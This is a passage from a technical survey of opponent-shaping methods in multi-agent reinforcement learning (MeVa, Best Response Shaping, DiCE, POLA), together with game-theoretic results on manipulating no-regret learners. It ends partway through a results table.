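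M-MAML looks as far ahead as M-FOS but gains much less. It chooses good initial parameters but then learns naively, so it can't adjust how it influences the opponent during the run.

In Chicken the starting policy matters more, but the evidence conflicts. Cooijmans and colleagues' implementation of M-MAML opened aggressively and beat LOLA 0.78 to −0.80, while Lu and colleagues' version lost −0.42 to 0.40.

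(Lu and colleagues' M-MAML results for matching pennies are invalid, as Cooijmans and colleagues discovered. The agent had trained for one side of the game and then played the other, where a good policy becomes a bad one. With separate training for each side, it won 0.10 from a naive learner and 0.05 from LOLA.)

### Meta-Value Learning

Cooijmans and colleagues combined a long horizon with gradual learning. Their method, Meta-Value Learning or MeVa, judges a pair of policies by all the returns that will follow as both agents keep learning. If θ stands for both agents' current parameters and θ′ for their parameters after the next update, the meta-value for agent 1 is

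M₁(θ) = V₁(θ) + μ M₁(θ′)

where μ is a discount factor for future updates. At μ = 0 the meta-value is just the present return, and following its gradient is naive learning. As μ approaches 1, distant updates count almost as much as the next one. The agent's rule is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁M₁(θ)

There is no formula for M₁, so a neural network learns to estimate it. Each training step compares the network's estimate for the current policies with the current return plus μ times its estimate for the next policies, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The agent then follows the gradient of the network's estimate. The agent doesn't need to differentiate through the opponent's learning rule, because the network has learned from experience what returns follow from the current policies.

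When both agents use MeVa, each anticipates the updates the other actually makes, as in COLA. MeVa also accounts for the agent's own later updates, which LOLA and COLA leave out.

Cooijmans and colleagues first tried MeVa in a game with two stable fixed points, one of which is better for both players. Naive learners converge to whichever point is nearer. LOLA reached the better point from slightly more starting positions than naive learners did, and a larger look-ahead rate hardly helped. With μ above 0.9, MeVa reached it from every starting position they tested.

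They then ran MeVa for 300 updates in the three matrix games, with MeVa's payoff first here:

| Game | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | −0.55, −2.00 | −1.15, −1.03 |
| Matching pennies | 0.24, −0.24 | 0.30, −0.30 |
| Chicken | 0.96, −0.98 | −0.23, 0.14 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner cooperated in about 97% of rounds and MeVa in about 48%. This is almost the harshest extortion possible, since the learner earned no more than it would have from mutual defection. Against LOLA, though, MeVa came off slightly worse. (The paper's text describes MeVa as extorting LOLA a little, but its scores show the opposite.)

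In matching pennies, MeVa won more from LOLA than M-FOS did, even though MeVa changes its policy by gradient steps, as LOLA does. An agent that looks far enough ahead can therefore exploit LOLA without jumping between unrelated policies.

Like M-FOS in the matrix games, MeVa requires access to the opponent's parameters. Its network takes whole policies as input, which is easy when a policy has ten parameters but hard when it has thousands. Cooijmans and colleagues call this its main weakness.

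### Best Response Shaping

An opponent can also take many learning steps against a policy that has stopped changing. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Best Response Shaping* that LOLA is vulnerable to this because it accounts for only one or a few steps of the opponent's learning. They make the same argument about POLA, a variant of LOLA whose update does not depend on how the policy is parameterised (*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*).

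Aghajohari and colleagues address this by training an agent against an opponent that has already finished adapting. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) had used a similar idea. In its inner loop, participants learn to respond to a fixed policy, and its outer loop improves that policy. Rerunning the inner loop after every policy change takes a lot of computation, so Aghajohari and colleagues replace it with a single neural network, the detective, which learns to respond well to any policy.

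The detective trains against current and earlier versions of the agent, with some noise added to their parameters. To find out how the agent will behave from a given position, the detective simulates short continuations of the game after each of its own possible moves and uses the average return for each move as an input to its decision.

Because the detective's moves depend on the agent's policy, the agent can calculate how a change in that policy would affect them. Its gradient is the average over played episodes of

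R₁ Σ [∇₁ log π₁(a | s) + ∇₁ log π₂(b | π₁, s)]

where R₁ is the agent's return, a and b are the two players' moves in state s, and π₁ and π₂ are their policies. The first part is an ordinary policy gradient. The second makes the agent's policy more like those that lead the detective to moves the agent profits from. It serves the same purpose as LOLA's shaping term, but the response it anticipates is a full adaptation.

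An agent trained against a best responder in a six-round prisoner's dilemma with exact returns learned an extortionate strategy, much as M-FOS did against the look-ahead best responder. Aghajohari and colleagues wanted an agent that also cooperates with itself, so they added self-play training. They prove that in symmetric games this is equivalent to rewarding both copies for their joint return. With this addition, the agent learned tit-for-tat.

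Best Response Shaping compared its agents with POLA agents in the Coin Game. The main opponent was a tree search, which simulates many continuations against the agent before each move to approximate a best reply. The search always cooperated with the Best Response Shaping agents. Against POLA agents, it sometimes took their coins and earned more than it could have by always cooperating.

| Agent's average reward | Best Response Shaping | POLA |
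|---|---|---|
| Against a copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Against an opponent that always defects | −0.11 | −0.03 |

Two unconditional cooperators earn 0.34 each, so the new agents cooperated with themselves almost perfectly. POLA agents defended better against constant defection but tended not to retaliate against isolated defections. In matches between the two types, POLA agents retaliated 22 of the 72 times the other agent defected while they cooperated. The agents from Best Response Shaping retaliated after 798 of 950 such defections.

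Two of the six POLA training runs produced agents that exploited cooperators and failed to cooperate with themselves. The other four produced more cooperative agents, which the tree search exploited.

This test is weaker evidence about learning rules than the M-FOS experiments. The POLA agents had finished training, so the search exploited a fixed policy that POLA had produced, not POLA's way of updating it. An exact tit-for-tat policy in the long iterated prisoner's dilemma would pass the same kind of test, since the best reply to it is to cooperate. LOLA often learns something close to tit-for-tat there, but M-FOS exploited LOLA anyway because LOLA was still learning.

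### What the longer horizon refutes

In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents earned −1.09 each. A player who replaced LOLA with the M-FOS agent trained by a genetic algorithm would gain 0.36 and lower its partner's score by 1.00. This refutes the broader hope that a pair of LOLA agents is a stable choice of learning rules. It doesn't contradict Foerster and colleagues' narrower claim about higher-order gradients, because M-FOS doesn't use them.

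An extra derivative improves the forecast of one step, but it doesn't let an agent accept a loss now to gain several updates later. M-FOS and MeVa can do that, and both beat LOLA in matching pennies, though second-order LOLA was never tested in that game. But in the prisoner's dilemma, MeVa and the PPO version of M-FOS both failed to exploit LOLA, and in Chicken LOLA usually won.

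## What repeated-game theory says about exploiting learners

The experiments with M-FOS and MeVa tested a few exploiters against a few learning rules. Game theorists have proved more general results in a simpler setting, where two players repeat a game with a fixed payoff table for T rounds. One player, the learner, follows a learning algorithm. The other, the optimiser, knows that algorithm and plans its whole sequence of moves against it. How much the optimiser can gain depends on which kinds of regret the algorithm keeps small.

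### The Stackelberg value

The benchmark is the optimiser's Stackelberg value, V, which is the highest payoff it could get by announcing and committing to a mix of actions before the learner moves. This assumes that the learner chooses its best reply to that mix and breaks ties in the optimiser's favour.

In one round of Chicken, V is 1, because a driver who commits to going straight makes the other swerve. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, V is −2, because the learner defects whatever the optimiser announces. In matching pennies, V is 0.

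A learning algorithm is manipulable if, in some game, an optimiser can earn more than V per round by a margin that does not vanish as T grows. The definition does not require the learner to lose anything.

### Regret and swap regret

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the optimiser's moves unchanged. If the optimiser played aₜ and the learner bₜ, and u is the learner's payoff, then

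R = max over b of Σₜ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

An algorithm is no-regret if R/T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the optimiser does.

Swap regret is how much more the learner would have earned under the best rule that assigns a replacement to each action, such as "whenever I played Left, play Mid instead, and whenever I played Right, keep it". No-swap-regret is a stricter requirement than no-external-regret, which covers only the rules that replace every action with the same one.

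Mean-based algorithms rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is far below the best action's. Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its total payoff.

### A learner with no regret that an optimiser can manipulate

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, constructed a game in which an optimiser beats its Stackelberg value. The optimiser chooses the row, and its payoff comes first. (The 0.1 stands for a small number that shrinks with T in the original.)

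| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid. If it commits to Bottom at most half the time, its payoff against Right is at most 0. So V is 0.

Now let the optimiser play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500 rounds, against a learner that always plays the action with the highest total so far. These are the totals each action would have earned:

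| After | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds of Top | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 50 rounds of Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 450 more rounds of Bottom | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

The optimiser earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game. The learner earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because playing Mid would have earned it 1 in each round where it played Right.

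*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why this plan fails against a no-swap-regret learner. Such a learner tracks its regret separately for the rounds in which it played each action. Once it starts playing Right, its regret for those rounds immediately shows that Mid would do better, and the 500 earlier rounds of Top no longer hide this.

Most of the optimiser's gain is not matched by a loss to the learner, which earns 0 per round here and between 0 and 0.1 in the game's Stackelberg equilibria.

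### How much an optimiser can earn

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser can secure almost V per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The optimiser plays its Stackelberg mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a unique best reply. Every other reply then earns the learner less by at least some fixed amount. If the learner's regret grows more slowly than T, the share of rounds in which it chooses those replies must shrink to zero as T grows.

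Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimiser cannot get noticeably more than V. In the rounds where the learner played Left, for example, Left must be nearly a best reply to the optimiser's average mix over those rounds, because otherwise the learner would have done better by swapping Left for another action. The optimiser therefore earns at most about V in those rounds, as if it had announced that mix in advance. The same holds for each of the learner's other actions, so the limit applies to the whole game.

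Any no-regret learner has the same protection in two special cases. The first is a constant-sum game, where anything the optimiser won beyond V would be regret for the learner. The second is a game in which the learner has only two actions, where no-regret implies no-swap-regret. The only possible swaps are to replace the first action with the second, to replace the second with the first, or to do both, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the gains from each.

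Mean-based learners with three or more actions have no such protection, as the example shows. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, give a linear programme for the most an optimiser can earn against any no-regret learner. In the example, this maximum is 1.05 per round, not far above the 0.9 from the simple two-phase plan. In every game, an optimiser can earn the maximum against some no-regret algorithm, but in some games it cannot earn that much against any mean-based algorithm.

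### Gradient learners

A naive learner in a one-round game moves its action probabilities along the gradient and projects them back to valid values. With a step size of about 1/√T, this is a no-regret algorithm. It is not mean-based, because old payoffs stop affecting its choices once a probability reaches 0 or 1, so it might avoid the exploitation described above.

However, it can still be manipulated. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives an example with three actions arranged in a circle. The optimiser earns 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The learner earns 1 if it is one step ahead of the optimiser, 0 if it matches, and 1/2 otherwise. The learner's best reply never includes an action that the optimiser plays more than a third of the time, so V is 1/3.

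Suppose the learner is playing action 2 with certainty. The optimiser also plays 2, and the learner's gradient moves it steadily from 2 to 3. As it moves, the chance of a match falls from 1 to 0, so the optimiser earns 1/2 on average. When the learner reaches 3, the optimiser switches to 3, and the process repeats around the circle. The learner also averages 1/2, the same as in the Stackelberg equilibrium. Its regret is negligible over every long stretch of rounds, but its swap regret is 1/4 per round. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) gives this example to show that adapting fast is not enough to prevent manipulation.

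A no-regret learner should be safe in matching pennies, but the shaper in the earlier one-round example won 0.1 per round from a naive learner because the learner's step size η was fixed. The standard regret bound for gradient ascent in that example is η/2 per round in the long run, which is 0.1 for η = 0.2, so the shaper won the most the bound allows. The learner could make this loss arbitrarily small by taking smaller steps.

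*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies the same effect in zero-sum games for a closely related family of algorithms. The surplus from the learner's delayed response is of order ηT over T rounds. The paper also shows that an optimiser needs no elaborate plan to come close to the best possible total. If it plays its best reply to the learner's current probabilities in every round, it falls short by at most the learner's regret bound.

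### Learners that an optimiser cannot manipulate

In two-player games with a fixed payoff table, a no-regret algorithm is non-manipulable if and only if it is no-swap-regret. Deng and colleagues proved one direction, and Mansour, Mohri and colleagues proved the other in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022).

Such algorithms are not hard to build. Hartline describes a standard construction that runs a separate copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for Left recommends what to play whenever the learner would have played Left, and learns only from its share of those rounds. The learner then chooses its action probabilities so that following all the recommendations leaves them unchanged. Because each copy has low regret, the learner would have gained little by replacing any action with another.

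The protection can take a long time to become effective. Hartline gives a game in which the optimiser earns 1 only when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner earns slightly less from Left than from Right. If the difference is 0.01, a learner whose swap regret is still 0.005 per round may concede 0.5 per round to the optimiser, even though V is 0.

Both halves of the theory weaken when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) contains a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser earns less than V. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show that an optimiser can sometimes manipulate a group of learners even though each of them is no-swap-regret. They construct algorithms that prevent manipulation of the group, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium in every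 round. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithms can prevent it in general.

### What learners gain and lose by being manipulable

Manipulation can greatly harm the learner. In auctions, a seller can extract a mean-based bidder's entire surplus. But Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, point to contract games in which both sides do better if the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

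They compare algorithms by their menus, where an algorithm's menu is the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an optimiser can bring about against it. In the three-column game above, a mean-based learner's menu includes 50% Top with Left, 5% Bottom with Left and 45% Bottom with Right, but a no-swap-regret learner's menu does not. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and the menu of every other no-regret algorithm includes everything on it.

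A learner that does not know the optimiser's payoffs cannot tell which item the optimiser will pick from its menu. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call one algorithm better than another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible optimiser and clearly more against some. By this standard, no algorithm is better than a no-swap-regret one, but in some games there is an algorithm better than multiplicative weights. Infinitely many other algorithms also have none better than them, so a learner with a good guess about the optimiser's payoffs may reasonably offer a larger menu.

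A learning rule that is hard to manipulate isn't necessarily a stable choice, either. Brown and colleagues consider a setting where both players choose an algorithm before play begins. Two no-swap-regret learners produce a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither player could gain by swapping one action for another. A pair of such algorithms is stable only if this pattern gives both players their Stackelberg values, because otherwise a player could gain by committing to a fixed strategy instead of learning.

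Chicken fails this test. Each driver's Stackelberg value is 1, but their payoffs never add up to more than 0, so at least one driver would gain by committing to go straight. Matching pennies and the one-round prisoner's dilemma pass, though in the dilemma the stable outcome is mutual defection. Brown and colleagues prove that almost every game without an equilibrium in fixed actions fails too. (Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception.)

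### The cost of computing the optimiser's plan

Deng and colleagues described the search for the most profitable plan against a mean-based learner as a control problem, in which the optimiser steers the running totals of the learner's actions. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) examined whether a fast algorithm could solve this problem.

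Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm for planning against a multiplicative-weights learner must, in some games, fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove this in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* by encoding a travelling-salesman problem in the payoff table, so that a nearly optimal plan would give a nearly optimal tour. In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and showed that letting the optimiser randomise does not help.

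These results do little to protect a learner in a small game, because the payoff tables in the hard cases grow with T. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives exact algorithms for small games against learners that only count the optimiser's past actions. The optimiser can also beat V without the best plan, as the two-phase example shows.

An optimiser that does not know the learner's payoffs must learn its Stackelberg strategy through play. Brown and colleagues found games where this takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner, because the learner's long memory makes it slow to reveal its best replies. A gradient learner forgets past play sooner, so an optimiser can probe it faster.

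### Applying the theorems to LOLA

The theorems are not useful if each round of the iterated prisoner's dilemma is counted separately. Against a fixed sequence of moves, defecting earns one point more per round than cooperating, so two tit-for-tat players each have a regret of 1 per round, and a no-regret learner must defect almost always. The two-action theorem would then limit the optimiser to −2, but M-FOS earned far more against a naive learner, which adjusts a conditional policy and does not minimise regret over single moves.

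A better translation treats each episode as one round and each memory-one policy as one action. V is then about −0.5, the limit given earlier for M-FOS against a best responder, and an extortionate policy can approach it. Against naive learners, M-FOS scored −0.51 and MeVa scored −0.55, both slightly below this value.

Even so, the naive learner is not a no-regret learner over policies. Against M-FOS it earned −2.14 per round, while permanent defection would have earned it at least −2, so its regret was at least 0.14 per round. One possible reason is its fixed step size. Another is that gradient ascent is guaranteed to have no regret only if the payoff is a concave function of the parameters, which rules out separate peaks. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) reports that a memory-one player's payoff is not concave, even against a single fixed opponent.

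A simple example is a learner playing against grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. With a discount factor of 0.96, a learner that cooperates with the same probability in every round earns −1.92 if that probability is 0, −2.35 if it is 0.5, and −1 if it is 1. From any starting probability below about 0.75, following the gradient leads the learner to permanent defection, where its regret is 0.92 per round however long it trains.

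The theorems also concern finite payoff tables and long horizons, whereas the experiments use a continuum of policies and a few hundred updates. Hartline notes that games with several moves in sequence require a stronger condition than no-swap-regret. Regret can instead be defined by how the opponent would have reacted to different play, but *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) cites proofs that a learner cannot always keep such regret low without observing the opponent's full strategy.

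LOLA fits the theory less well than the naive learner does, because it can have high regret even against an opponent that never changes. With a high look-ahead rate, it has a regret of 1 per round against the always-cooperating partner in the earlier example. In one-round Chicken, the false forecast that makes two LOLA drivers crash can also make one LOLA driver keep going straight against a driver who will never swerve. The LOLA driver then gets −100 per round instead of the −1 it would get by swerving. The committed driver also gets −100, although it could have secured almost 1 per round against any no-regret learner.

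## Estimating the shaping term from samples

Most of the results so far come from games where a computer can calculate both players' returns and their derivatives exactly. Larger games have no formula for the return, so a LOLA agent has to estimate its shaping term from the episodes it plays. Foerster and colleagues derived an estimator and concluded that LOLA "scales to large parameter and input spaces", but later experiments give good reason to doubt this.

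### The policy-gradient estimator

Let τ be an episode, meaning one complete play of the game. Its probability p(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the game's own random events, of agent 1's moves under its policy π₁, and of agent 2's moves under π₂. If R₂(τ) is the discounted reward that agent 2 collects in the episode, its expected return is

V₂ = Σ p(τ) R₂(τ)

Once an episode is over, R₂(τ) is just a number, and the policies affect only how likely the episode was. The derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p, so

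∇₂V₂ = E[R₂ s₂], with s₂ = ∇₂ log π₂(τ)

where E stands for the average over episodes. The vector s₂ is agent 2's score. It gives the direction in which agent 2 would have to change its parameters to make its own moves in that episode more likely. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so s₂ is the sum of one score per move. An agent can therefore estimate its gradient by playing a batch of episodes and averaging R₂s₂.

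The shaping term also needs the mixed derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂. Neither R₂ nor s₂ depends on θ₁, so differentiating again only adds agent 1's score:

∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[R₂ s₁ s₂ᵀ]

Suppose that, by chance, agent 1 reciprocates cooperation more than usual in some episodes, and agent 2 cooperates more than usual in some episodes. If agent 2 does especially well in the episodes where both happen, the corresponding entry of the matrix is positive. More reciprocity from agent 1 would then push agent 2's learning towards cooperation.

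A reward cannot depend on later moves, so Foerster and colleagues multiplied each reward only by the scores up to its own round. This removes some noise and leaves the average unchanged:

∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[Σₜ γᵗ r₂ₜ S₁ₜ S₂ₜᵀ]

Here r₂ₜ is agent 2's reward in round t, and S₁ₜ and S₂ₜ are the sums of each agent's scores from the opening round to round t. The agent multiplies this matrix by ∇₂V₁, which it also estimates from play. (If both estimates come from the same episodes, their errors are correlated, and the product can be slightly wrong even on average.)

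### Why the estimate is noisy

Suppose both agents cooperate with probability one half in every round, regardless of history, and each sets this probability by passing a single parameter through a sigmoid. The score is then +1/2 for each cooperation and −1/2 for each defection. Over n rounds, the sum of an agent's scores has mean zero and standard deviation √n/2, and the product of the two agents' sums has standard deviation n/4. The estimator therefore multiplies the reward in round 100 by a random number of typical size 25, compared with 0.25 in the first round, even though none of the earlier moves affected that reward.

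Discounting limits this growth. With a discount factor of 0.96, the weighted product peaks around rounds 24 and 25 at a typical size of 2.3, which is still nine times its typical size in the first round.

Each further derivative multiplies the reward by another sum of scores. The noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the batch has to grow with the square of the noise:

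| Derivative | Noise on the reward in round n grows as | Episodes needed for a reward ten times as late |
|---|---|---|
| First | √n | 10 times as many |
| Mixed second | n | 100 times as many |
| Third | n√n | 1,000 times as many |

(The table leaves out discounting.) The last row applies to second-order LOLA.

Rewards in this example average −1.5 per round. The estimator multiplies this constant by the random product, which adds noise even though the constant doesn't affect which moves were better. Subtracting an estimate of the expected reward, called a baseline, removes much of this noise.

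### Sampled LOLA in 2018

Foerster and colleagues tested the estimator with batches of 4,000 episodes, again training 50 pairs of each kind:

| Pairs of agents | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA: tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| LOLA: average reward in the prisoner's dilemma | −1.06 | −1.17 |
| Naive: tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma | 20.8% | 20.0% |
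| LOLA: equilibrium play in matching pennies | 98.8% | 93.2% |
| Naive: equilibrium play in matching pennies | 0% | 13.2% |

An average of −1.17 is equivalent to eight or nine of the 50 pairs defecting, compared with three for exact gradients. Sampling therefore reduced cooperation somewhat, but the LOLA pairs still did far better than the naive ones. These policies had only five parameters, so the experiment tested how well LOLA tolerates noise, but not whether it can handle large policies.

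In the Coin Game, which tested larger policies, each agent was a recurrent neural network that saw the positions of both players and the coin. Over ten training runs, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners took both colours indiscriminately. A player earns one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. If a share c of the coins a pair picks up are the right colour, the pair's combined score is therefore 2c − 1 points per coin. This is about 0.6 for LOLA agents, compared with 1 for full cooperation and 0 for naive learners.

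With opponent modelling, the share fell to about 60%, or 0.2 points per coin. The LOLA agent fits a neural network to the other player's observed moves by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make those moves most probable. It keeps refitting the network to recent data because the other player keeps changing. The fitted network may play like the real one, but its parameters will differ, because rearranging a network's units changes its parameters but not its behaviour. Foerster and colleagues attribute the lower score to the noise and bias that opponent modelling adds to the gradients.

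The fitted network also doesn't reveal what the other player wants. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) deals with agents that don't know each other's utility functions. It fits a statistical model to the opponent's past learning steps and uses that model to predict the next step directly.

Another reason the Coin Game figures are unreliable is that, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the original code contained bugs that make the results irreproducible. One bug always awarded the coin to the red player when both players reached it together. Foerster co-wrote both this paper and the original LOLA paper.

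The sampled experiments also paired each algorithm only with a copy of itself. They show how well LOLA agents cooperate with each other when gradient estimates are noisy, but LOLA's advantage over a naive learner and its results against older algorithms came from experiments with exact gradients.

### DiCE

Researchers usually write a surrogate loss, an expression whose derivative is the gradient estimator, and let software differentiate it instead of programming the estimator by hand. For agent 2's policy gradient, the surrogate loss is R₂ log π₂(τ), with R₂ treated as a constant. Differentiating it once with respect to θ₂ gives the correct estimator, R₂s₂.

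Differentiating the result with respect to θ₁ gives zero, because neither R₂ nor s₂ contains θ₁. In reality θ₁ affects which episodes occur, but the surrogate loss no longer contains that dependence. A LOLA agent programmed this way would have no shaping term and would learn like a naive agent.

One can build a new surrogate loss after each differentiation, but this too can give wrong answers. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, give an example. Let x be 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and let the cost be 1 − θ if x is 1 and 1 + θ if x is 0. The expected cost is

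θ(1 − θ) + (1 − θ)(1 + θ) = 1 + θ − 2θ²

The second derivative of the expected cost is −4, but the surrogate method gives −2. Changing θ changes both the probability of x and the cost, and the second derivative is the sum of two terms of −2, each combining both effects. The method treats the sampled cost as a constant wherever it multiplies a score, so it loses one of these terms. The same error can occur in reinforcement learning when the reward includes a bonus for varied play, because the bonus depends on the policy's parameters.

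The repair is an operator that the paper calls MagicBox. Let ℓ be the sum of the log-probabilities of some set of moves, and let stop(ℓ) have the same value as ℓ but count as a constant in differentiation. Then

□ = exp(ℓ − stop(ℓ))

The value of □ is always 1, so multiplying a reward by it changes nothing. Its derivative is □∇ℓ, which contains the score and also □ itself. The next differentiation therefore produces another score, and so on at every order:

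∇²□ = □(∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ + ∇²ℓ)

The DiCE objective is Σₜ γᵗ □ₜ rₜ, where □ₜ covers all moves by both players up to round t. Differentiating agent 2's objective with respect to θ₂ and then θ₁ gives the estimator that "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" derives by hand. DiCE automates the calculation and extends it to any order, but it doesn't by itself reduce the noise in the estimate of the mixed derivative.

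### LOLA-DiCE

LOLA with DiCE works without the Taylor expansion. An agent computes one update as follows:

1. It copies the opponent's parameters and plays a batch of episodes in simulation.
2. It updates the copy by an estimated gradient step, while the software keeps track of how that step depends on the agent's own parameters.
3. It repeats the first two steps if it wants to look more than one update ahead.
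4. It plays a new batch against the updated copy and differentiates its own return through the whole chain.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, DiCE estimates from 100,000 samples had a correlation of 0.999 with the true gradient and 0.97 with the true second derivatives. A baseline was essential for accuracy. In the learning experiment, LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate in the five runs using batches of only 64 episodes of 150 rounds, while the original sampled LOLA did not learn stably with such small batches.

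This is a large reduction from the earlier 4,000 episodes. The policies again had five parameters, but the methods differed in several ways. LOLA-DiCE dropped the Taylor expansion and could take several look-ahead steps. Since both methods estimate the same mixed derivative on average, the gain must come from changes like these and from how they handle noise.

### Reducing the noise

*Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) replaces the sampled returns in the DiCE objective with advantages. The advantage of a move is how much better it is than the policy's average move in the same situation. A second network, the critic, usually has to estimate it. A good critic makes the numbers that multiply the scores smaller and less random. In decision problems with five states and exactly known values, the new estimates of derivatives up to the third order approached the true values much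 faster than DiCE's as the batch grew.

The method can also discount earlier moves. If two moves are k rounds apart, the product of their scores is weighted by λᵏ. At λ = 1 the estimate is unbiased if the advantages are correct. Lower values reduce the noise but add bias to second and higher derivatives. In two tasks with simulated robots, λ = 1 was too noisy, and in one of them a small positive value gave noticeably faster learning.

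This discount could harm LOLA, which Farquhar and colleagues didn't test. Shaping in the prisoner's dilemma depends on how one agent's move affects the other's reply a round later. In the earlier example, where a shaper returns a share r of a constant learner's cooperation, λ multiplies the entire shaping term, so at λ = 0 the shaper would be a naive learner.

*Storchastic* (2021) points out that an earlier baseline for higher derivatives did not reduce the noise in the product of the scores of two separate random choices, and proposes one that does. LOLA's estimator is made up of such products, with one score from each agent.

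The same difficulty exists for ordinary first derivatives. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) describes score-based estimates as unbiased but often very noisy. Differentiating through a simulator is usually less noisy but can be biased where the return jumps, as it does when an agent switches from cooperation to defection.

### Predicting a step that is itself noisy

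LOLA's formula assumes that the opponent follows its expected gradient, but a learner that plays episodes follows an estimate from a finite batch. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, studied methods that differentiate through a learning step and proved that estimators of the DiCE type are biased when the learner takes sampled steps. The bias arises because these estimators include a product of scores that appears in the second derivative of an expected return but not in the derivative of a sampled step.

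An unbiased gradient needs a sampling correction, which accounts for how the parameters affect the data that the learner will see. Vuorio and colleagues tested this by tuning a learner's step-size schedule on bandit problems, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Following the corrected gradient led to the same local optimum as following an unbiased numerical gradient, whereas following the DiCE gradient led away from it. The correction multiplies later returns by the scores of the whole earlier batch, so its variance grows with the size of that batch.

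Their experiments did not include opponent shaping, where the argument works out differently. With the episodes held fixed, agent 2's sampled step doesn't depend on θ₁. Agent 1 influences the step only by affecting which episodes occur, so the whole shaping effect is a sampling correction. For a small look-ahead rate, this correction again gives E[R₂ s₁ s₂ᵀ], so LOLA's estimator is correct to first order. It goes wrong when the opponent takes large steps based on small batches, because the average result of noisy steps then differs from the result of the average step.

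*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found signs of this problem in LOLA-DiCE. Sampling error in the predicted step could lower performance. Using more samples or calculating the step exactly improved performance, as did reusing episodes from earlier policies.

### The same policy, a different update

LOLA has another weakness that exists even with exact returns: its update depends on how the agents' policies are parameterised. Take again the shaper with reciprocity r and the learner that cooperates at a constant rate q. The LOLA gradient on r was

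−q + 2η(2 − r)

With r = 0.6, q = 0.8 and η = 0.5, this is −0.8 + 1.4 = 0.6, so the shaper becomes more reciprocal.

If the learner instead stores its policy as u = 2q, it plays exactly as before, but a one-unit change in u changes q by only half a unit. This halves both the mixed derivative and the shaper's gain from a change in the learner's parameter, so the shaping term falls to a quarter of its value, from 1.4 to 0.35. The gradient becomes −0.45, so the shaper becomes less reciprocal, even though the game, the policies and the look-ahead rate are the same.

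The second forecast is correct if the learner takes its gradient steps in u, because q then changes only a quarter as fast. But an agent that sees only the learner's moves can't tell which parameterisation the learner uses, so when LOLA uses opponent modelling, its update depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

The agent's own parameterisation matters too. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* tested this with three sets of agents in the prisoner's dilemma, using exact returns. The first set had a separate parameter for each situation, as in the original LOLA experiments, and the second had neural network policies. In the third, raising the parameter for the situation "I cooperated and the other defected" by one unit also lowered the inputs to the sigmoid in every other situation by two units. These agents can still represent every policy, but the change affects which policies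 a gradient step reaches.

The table gives the learned probabilities of cooperating at the original payoffs, averaged over 20 runs and both agents, with the agent's own last move first. (Outer POLA is a method explained below.)

| Rule and policy | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, separate parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
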